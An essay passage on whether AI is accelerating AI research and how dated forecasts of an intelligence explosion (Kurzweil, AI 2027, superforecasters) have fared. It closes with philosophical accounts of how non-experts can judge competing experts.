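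Anthropic's published estimates had been lower. In April 2026, it said that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. According to Benzinga (2026), it said in August that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less sure of this because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

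The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but it matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold.

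### Working back from faster progress to faster researchers

If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The first separates better algorithms from bigger training runs, which together determine effective compute. If each used to double effective compute twice a year, there were four doublings a year in total. At twice that pace there are eight. If training compute still supplies only two, algorithms must supply six, three times as many as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress is about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens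 the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

In the second step, researchers need experimental compute as well as labour to find better algorithms. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas model in which the two matter about equally. Labour then has an exponent of 0.5, so without extra compute, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. This gives a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

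The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to keep progress steady. At the new pace, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, while the number of human researchers grows at about the same rate as before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be about 10 times after several months, but says substantially more or less is plausible.

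A tenfold speed-up in this sense would be as if Anthropic's researchers experienced ten days for every day that passed outside. It differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

The second step squares the result of the first, so a small error at the start becomes a large one. The table applies the first two steps to different values for the overall pace, assuming that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

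| Overall pace (before = 1) | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or of 3, and changing only the pace from 1.3 to 3 raises the labour speed-up from about 2 to 25. Kwa's figure of 2.8 for researchers would fit an overall pace of 1.4, the estimate METR got from all developers' models. The match may be a coincidence, since Kwa wrote four months earlier and counted only help with coding.

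The weights are just as uncertain. Ho and Whitfill guessed from OpenAI's spending that compute supplied two-thirds of the research input. If so, the second step would cube the result instead of squaring it, and labour would have to speed up about 16 to 27 times to double the overall pace. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour can at most double research effort, so AI labour alone could hardly make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. So if METR and Cotra are right about the pace and its cause, compute has been a weaker bottleneck than many sceptics expect.

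Cotra finds it striking that the estimate of about 10 is so close to the 12 that Anthropic staff reported in emoji polls. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, which seems right after the 2025 trial. The calculation gives a good reason to think that researchers have sped up more than the overall pace has, but agreement with a poll doesn't make the figure of 10 much more reliable.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

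Anthropic has kept adding staff and chips, so METR's result can't show that the loop has crossed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it didn't rule out growth in compute. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year raises research input about 1.6-fold a year, even without help from AI.

The doubling of the rate may also be a one-time change, though there are hints that the index is still getting steeper. dprkay suspects that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and doubled only recently, but adds that the whole pattern could be noise.

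*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant to the argument about chips and slow experiments, and some forecasters moved their dates forward after reading the assessment. Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found good evidence that they are weak or just found no sign of them yet.

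Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. When models solve nearly every task in a test, further improvement barely changes their scores, so an acceleration can look like a slowdown. The most informative experiment would hold a research group's staff and compute fixed, give the group successive generations of AI, and test whether its rate of discovery kept rising.

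## How dated predictions are made and how they have turned out

Without a date, the prediction that AI will set off an intelligence explosion can never be proved wrong, because the explosion could always happen later. Forecasters have mostly arrived at dates by extending trends in computer hardware, trusting their intuition, or building models and scenarios of AI progress. Some predictions from each method can now be compared with what happened.

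### Kurzweil's route to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) says that basic measures of information technology, such as how much computing a dollar buys, follow smooth exponential curves, even through wars and recessions. He argues that this happens because engineers use each generation of technology to design the next, and because researchers look harder for a replacement when one kind of hardware nears its limits, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s. He traces the curve for computing back to the American census of 1890.

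To get a date from a curve, a forecaster has to decide which point on it matters. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, puts a human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and ten billion brains, roughly the human race, at 10^26. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the rest of the argument roughly as follows.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second.
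2. The world will by then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore perform 10^26 calculations per second, as many as all human brains together.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the fourth step, in 2045. He predicted that in 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person in conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his stronger claim that AI will be able to do everything any human can do by 2029.

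The arithmetic is correct but requires very fast growth. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 in 14 years takes about 30 doublings, or one every five or six months. At the Moore's law pace of one doubling every two years, 14 years would bring seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase. The 2045 date therefore requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, which Kurzweil says it has done for more than a century.

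The choice of a billion is also arbitrary. AI Impacts asks why the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough to count, since each year's new hardware would by then match the whole human race. Hardware also needs software, which Kurzweil expected researchers to get by scanning and modelling the brain. He never estimated in years whether this work would keep pace with the hardware, and companies instead built their leading systems by training on text. His 2029 date could still be about right, but part of the reasoning behind it has failed.

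Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns by imagining small changes to history. Kurzweil applies the law to biological evolution and to technology in general. A few more meteor impacts could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed the industrial revolution, so the law is very hard to believe in this broad form. It is much easier to believe when limited to computing, because it is difficult to think of a plausible accident that would have left technological civilisation standing for the past 50 years but stopped computers from improving exponentially.

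### How Kurzweil's earlier predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made predictions for 2009 that he has graded himself more than once. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes an early review that covered 108 predictions, and his later, longer review covered 147. Armstrong and colleagues split the text into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, which produced 531 judgements.

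| Grader | Predictions | Right | Nearly right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early version | 108 | 89 | 13 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 | 115 | 12 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 27% of judgements | 15% of judgements | 42% |

The volunteers called 46% of the statements false or weakly false and could not classify the other 11% (the figures are rounded). A second group of volunteers, working without randomisation, found 57% false or weakly false. Alex Knapp of Forbes also judged most of the predictions wrong, according to The New Atlantis. Yet the 86% figure is the one people repeat. Luu, who reviewed the records of several futurists, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calling it "stunning". Diamandis had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

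Much of the gap comes from how generously the grader reads the wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people carried devices in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked that correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. For predictions that a product would exist, he accepted a single specialised version, such as a military display that projected images onto the eye.

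He was also flexible about dates. He argued that his predictions were for decades, so something still a few years off in 2009 counted as "essentially correct". This explains less of the gap than it seems to, because the volunteers also accepted anything that had come true by 2011. They were stricter about loose readings, since their instructions stressed that a prediction had to be useful to somebody planning in 1999, and a statement that comes true only under a loose reading is not much use for planning.

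The results also depend on how claims are counted. If a sentence makes one correct claim and one incorrect one, a grader can record a partial success, or a success and a failure. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post about the volunteers' results, suggests that both sides may have their facts wrong, because outsiders often don't know about the newest products and Kurzweil tends to overestimate how widespread new products are.

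Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive for such specific predictions ten years ahead. They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions, which suggested to them that he doesn't learn well from his mistakes, and they advised paying more attention to his curves than to his judgement. That seems fair, but 42% is hard to interpret because nobody knows how another well-informed engineer of 1999 would have scored on the same statements.

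His predictions for 2019, from the same book, were less accurate. In a later exercise of the same kind, 34 volunteers judged about half of them plainly false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. The predictions most consistently judged false concerned virtual reality. Twenty years leave more room for error than ten, which is a reason for caution about a date 40 years after the book that proposed it. Most of these predictions concern products and how people use them, so even a perfect score on wearable computers would be little evidence about whether AI research done by AI will compound.

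### Dates from intuition

Many forecasters have made predictions without using a curve. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. The predicted dates were often 50 years apart.

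About a third of the predictions (34 of the 95) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. One cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work sound important but too distant for anyone to check during the forecaster's career. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespans could be estimated gave a date within five years of their expected death, so the data did not bear out the popular suspicion that ageing technologists expect AI just in time to save them from death.

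The paper's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The comparison had apparently used a column recording how each forecaster arrived at a predicted date, in which "expert authority" was one option. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil, Good and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

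Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the forecasters' actual occupations. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
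| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups seem to differ. People trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) expected it soonest, and people outside the field expected it latest. The table can't show who was right. The AGI researchers may have known more, or people who already thought AGI was close may have been more likely to work on it.

Armstrong and Sotala also thought it a bad sign that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked like the rest. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction of it had either failed or was still open, and the failures were the ones with the earliest dates. A forecaster who said "20 years" in 1970 was badly wrong, but the same forecast made in 2010 points to 2030, which no longer looks unreasonable.

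Their distinction between "grind" and "insight" has held up better. Project managers can often predict how long a large amount of ordinary work (grind) will take, but nobody can predict when someone will have a missing idea (insight). Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 that was still unsolved when they wrote. They pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved, and that predictions of insight would need much wider margins of error than predictions of grind. Anyone who predicts superhuman AI by extending a trend assumes that the remaining work is grind, or at least that people will keep having new ideas at the usual rate.

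### How AI 2027 and its model reach a date

The most discussed dated forecast of recent years is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced it. The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would plausibly follow from the last, then discarded the whole draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

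In August 2021, before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo published a scenario for the years to 2026 that correctly anticipated models reasoning in written steps, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing 100 million dollars. But that scenario mostly extended existing trends, whereas *AI 2027* describes, in its last year, machines doing research better than people, which has no precedent.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely single year (the mode), but many readers took it for the year by which the authors thought the event was more likely than not to have happened (the median). The two can be far apart. If a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 45% to later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion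 was 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later. One co-author suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

The group's numerical forecasts come from a separate tool, the AI Futures Model. It first estimates when companies will have an Automated Coder, meaning AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Early versions extrapolated METR's measure of task length, but nobody knows what task length would be enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would be.

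*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, describes a method the group prefers. It needs only three numbers: how much AI speeds up programmers now, how fast that gain is growing, and how large it would be with an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's estimates were a speed-up of 2 times, a gain that doubles every five months, and a final speed-up of 20 times. The gain is the speed-up minus 1, so it has to grow from 1 to 19:

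time needed = 5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model also accounts for changes in staff and computing, and for the effect of AI on its own progress, but it gives similar results. The table shows the results of changing one of the three numbers at a time.

| Change | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 4 times, as Anthropic staff reported | 13 | September 2027 |
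| Speed-up today is 1.2 times | 33 | May 2029 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs a speed-up of 32 times | 25 | September 2028 |

The formula is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. Estimates of the present speed-up come largely from self-reports and small studies, and choosing a different estimate moves the predicted date by well over a year. Predicting when AI will automate coding now depends on how much it helps programmers today. This is an improvement, because researchers can at least try to measure that.

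Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because methods based on task length, programmers' speed-up and company revenue gave him almost the same date. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because he already had a view on the date when he chose the inputs for all three. The update acknowledges that unconscious bias was possible and that one author, Eli Lifland, saw some results of the simple version before settling his own inputs.

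### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) publicly graded their group's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared each measurable prediction for 2025 with events and concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of within 2027. The scenario had the takeoff starting at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication, and dividing 21 by 0.65 gives 32 months, or December 2027. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gives a range of 70% to 90%.

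This average combines overestimates and underestimates. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, above the predicted 18 billion. The most relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is how much AI speeds up AI research. Progress on that measure was behind the prediction, mainly because the forecasters had decided that their estimate for early 2025 was too high.

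A forecast's grade can depend heavily on the grading method. METR's task lengths grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from about 65% to 75%. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September and called the scenario about a month behind. The scenario had been out for only six months, so a one-month delay means a pace of about 83%. The reviewer also noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

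By its authors' own account, the scenario clearly missed on some predictions for 2026. It predicted that China's government would merge the work of the country's AI companies by the middle of the year, and that the leading American company would protect itself against organised cybercriminals and disloyal staff. Neither seems to have happened. The scenario also greatly overestimated how prominent AI would be in surveys of public concern.

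Even so, this is a far better record than Kurzweil's self-assessment, because the authors published a spreadsheet, reported a figure that made them look too hasty, and counted the bad categories. But they chose the categories and did the marking themselves.

### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

A forecaster's revisions are another kind of record. The table gives the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. Most entries come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the earliest entries are rough reconstructions.

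| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (first half for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his date 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025. Repeated revisions in the same direction usually mean the forecaster is reacting too slowly, because someone who has accounted for all the evidence should be as likely to be surprised in one direction as in the other. By that test, he was much too cautious for years. Both men then moved their dates later during 2025. Several newspapers reported this as a large retreat, but they exaggerated the change by comparing the scenario's most likely year with a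 later median.

The dates moved earlier again in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed this to coding agents improving faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. He made that change as a judgement, not because a measurement required it, after a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him.

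The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, mainly because METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

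They infer from METR's figures that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and 2^0.8 is about 1.7.) The speed-up from AI is therefore five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although only months earlier the same group had graded overall progress as slower than the scenario. They say the result surprised them. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

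They then calculated dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
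| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these five dates fall in 2027, but they are not independent evidence, because they draw heavily on METR's report and on figures from one company. The February date in the last row also comes from the extreme tail of a model that had just failed, for reasons its developers have not yet worked out. Fewer than one in 25 of the runs based on Kokotajlo's inputs had produced such a large speed-up.

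When something happens that had less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation is wrong. If the overall pace is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2 times, which removes much of the reason for the November revision. The forecasters said they wrote quickly because they considered the matter urgent. Their new dates are reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, but the dates are at least as uncertain as that estimate.

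### Sceptics and superforecasters by the same standard

The best test of predictions that AI will progress slowly is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated forecasts for four months. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the first 38 questions turned out. Four were about AI, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

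| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. By that measure, the superforecasters averaged 0.82 on these four and the experts 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The four outcomes are closely related, so this is nearer to one big surprise than to four, but the people expecting slow progress still scored worst.

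Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters' accuracy was almost the same as the experts', so the results don't show that superforecasters are poor forecasters. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general, since both expected green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to advance much faster than they did. But forecasting individually, neither group beat a simple program that extended the current trend. This gives some support to forecasting by extending trends, at least over a few years and on questions where there is no special reason to expect the trend to break.

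It is too early to check the superforecasters' long-range predictions. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that they expected an AI to pass four set tests, including a two-hour conversation with a determined interrogator, in 2060, while the experts expected this in 2046. One reason teams gave for later dates was the poor record of earlier AI forecasters, including Kurzweil. But a poor record is a reason to be less certain about both early and late dates, so it can't justify giving AGI only a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, as the superforecasters did.

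Some of the answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The second period includes the first, so its probability can't be lower. The AI experts' median fell further, from 15% to 5%. Both groups had thought about AI for months, but they still seem to have had no settled view of such remote possibilities.

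In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of ordinary language, while AI researchers expected quick success. Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was often right and for the right reasons, although the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, should have been more reliable by any normal measure of expertise. But Dreyfus also thought that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do. Computers have since surpassed the best human chess players, and in 2011 one beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay.

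Careful forecasters who took rapid progress seriously have made similar errors. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, because the year had not brought unusually fast progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) then reported a large underestimate. Its author had expected AI to manage software tasks that were easy and cheap to check at about four times the length METR's figures suggested, but the true factor seemed to be about 20.

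Unlike most sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of dated predictions, which he published on 1 January 2018 and grades every year. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year, and some say "not in my lifetime", which he defines as after 2049. Such predictions are honest and easy to check, but they fail only if the event comes early. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is right whether the event comes in 2031 or 2090. A high score therefore shows that his limits are rarely too late, but not how much too early they are. He sometimes adds a "by" date, which is a better test because the prediction can then also fail if the event comes late.

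### Judging forecasts of something that has never happened

A good record on benchmarks, revenue or gadgets shows that a forecaster can follow a trend and is willing to be checked. An intelligence explosion would be a break in the trend, or at least a stretch of it far steeper than any so far. The only direct evidence on whether skill at forecasting trends carries over to forecasting such a change comes from the tournament, where participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter were neither more nor less worried than the others. The test covered only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, so the result doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant. It does mean that nobody can settle the argument by adopting the date given by the forecaster with the best score.

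Forecasting records are more useful on narrower questions. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires AI to get better at particular kinds of research work, and people who expected slow improvement have mostly been wrong since 2022. But there are hardly any predictions to grade on whether a faster start leads to continuing acceleration. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would win a mathematics medal by 2025 could still be wrong about what happens when it runs a laboratory.

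The next predictions to come due will also be hard to score. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is weeks or months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but called the prediction unlikely to come true and said a more precise one with earlier milestones would have been better. It will be just as hard to tell whether a Superhuman AI Researcher exists, because the definition depends on which a company would prefer if it had to choose between its AI and the world's best researchers, and no company is going to face that choice. If 2027 ends with AI doing nearly all the research and people still on the payroll, the graders will disagree much as they did about iPods and jewellery. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause would make them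 impossible to score.

Even a clear result may provide little evidence about which group forecasts better. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and the AI experts, only five of whom answered, put it at 9%. If he does, the experts will have given nine times as much probability to what happened. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of less than 1.1, which is almost no evidence that either group is better.

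## How a non-expert can identify an expert

Forecasting records can't yet show who is right about an intelligence explosion, and most people can't check the technical arguments. They still have to decide whom to believe when well-informed people disagree. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gives the standard modern version of the problem. He imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject worth relying on. The novice can't judge the answers, and so has to judge the people who give them. In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of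 it, even if the expert's own conclusions are wrong. Two people who contradict each other about an intelligence explosion may both be experts in the weaker sense, though at least one of them must be wrong.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their past success.

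Much of what experts argue is "esoteric", meaning a novice can't check it, but a novice can still follow how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because people can learn to debate well without knowing the subject. The order of publication can also mislead readers of written debates. Someone who reads Chollet's essay and then Yudkowsky's reply sees an objection to each of Chollet's points, partly because Yudkowsky wrote second.

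Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose an expert, X, would assert a claim with a probability of 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. X's assertion is then twice as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who started at 50% should move to 67%. If another person, Y, agrees with X, that multiplies the factor of two by:

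(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

A devoted follower of X agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Who agrees with X | Strength of evidence | Probability that the claim is true |
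|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| A hundred devoted followers | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| One person who checked part of X's work, and would agree 90% of the time if X were right and 75% if X were wrong | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| One independent expert as good as X | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Nine independent experts as good as X | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

Experts who have never met can also lack independence because, as Goldman points out, people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group. The published estimates of *r* share authors and data, and several of the forecasts from November 2026 rely on METR's assessment of a single company. If ten such forecasters agree, they provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would.

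In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but holds that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers can provide some evidence if they chose carefully whom to follow. If a hundred capable people compared several experts and all picked the same one, their choice is a reason to trust that expert, even if they now repeat everything the expert says.

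Credentials are another form of agreement, because institutions give them to people who have learned the methods and facts that the institutions already accept. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the field that awards it. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. No university offers a degree in intelligence explosions, so a novice has to rely on credentials, publications and prizes from related subjects.

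A non-expert can often find out who pays an expert more easily than whether the expert is right. Goldman describes a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference doesn't show which reports were wrong, since companies may have sponsored research mainly on their most promising drugs. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. If all its researchers benefit from exaggerating their results, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

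Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. Novices can use it because many claims they can't check now become easy to check later. Most people don't know whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see the answer. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have knowledge that the novice lacks, especially if the questions have too many possible answers for lucky guesses. People trained by that expert probably have some of the same knowledge. But novices often can't find out an expert's record, and a good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

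### Anderson's four tests

Goldman thought the novice's prospects were mixed. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can judge which scientists to trust, using global warming as her example. Her criteria cover expertise, honesty, accountability to other researchers, and consensus.

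Laypeople are at the bottom of Anderson's scale of expertise, followed by people with science degrees in distant subjects and scientists with doctorates in other fields. An outsider with a relevant skill, such as a statistician checking a field's use of statistics, ranks higher. Above that are people with a doctorate in the field itself, then active researchers, then those whose work other researchers build on, and then the leaders of the field.

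Signs of dishonesty include plagiarism, invented data and persistently misrepresenting opponents. A conflict of interest is also a reason for doubt. Accountable researchers submit their work to their peers, share their data and respond to criticism. A novice can sometimes see that someone isn't responding to criticism, even without knowing the subject. In Anderson's example, a person who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils of transitional forms between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the other person repeats the original claim.

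Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a large majority of varied and trustworthy experts agree, and then to accept their conclusion even if a few scientists dissent.

These tests suit climate science much better than the intelligence explosion. The scale assumes that the question belongs to a single field, but a chip designer near the top of one field's scale may be near the bottom of another's. Much of the relevant work appears in company reports and blog posts, so a novice who insisted on peer review would exclude some of the people who know most. Companies also withhold data for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell a good reason from an excuse. Even working out what most of a scientific literature assumes takes skills that people usually learn as research students.

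Experts have not reached a consensus on the intelligence explosion, so Anderson would advise suspending judgement. That is reasonable for someone who is merely curious, but officials who have to decide on a law before experts agree need at least a rough probability.

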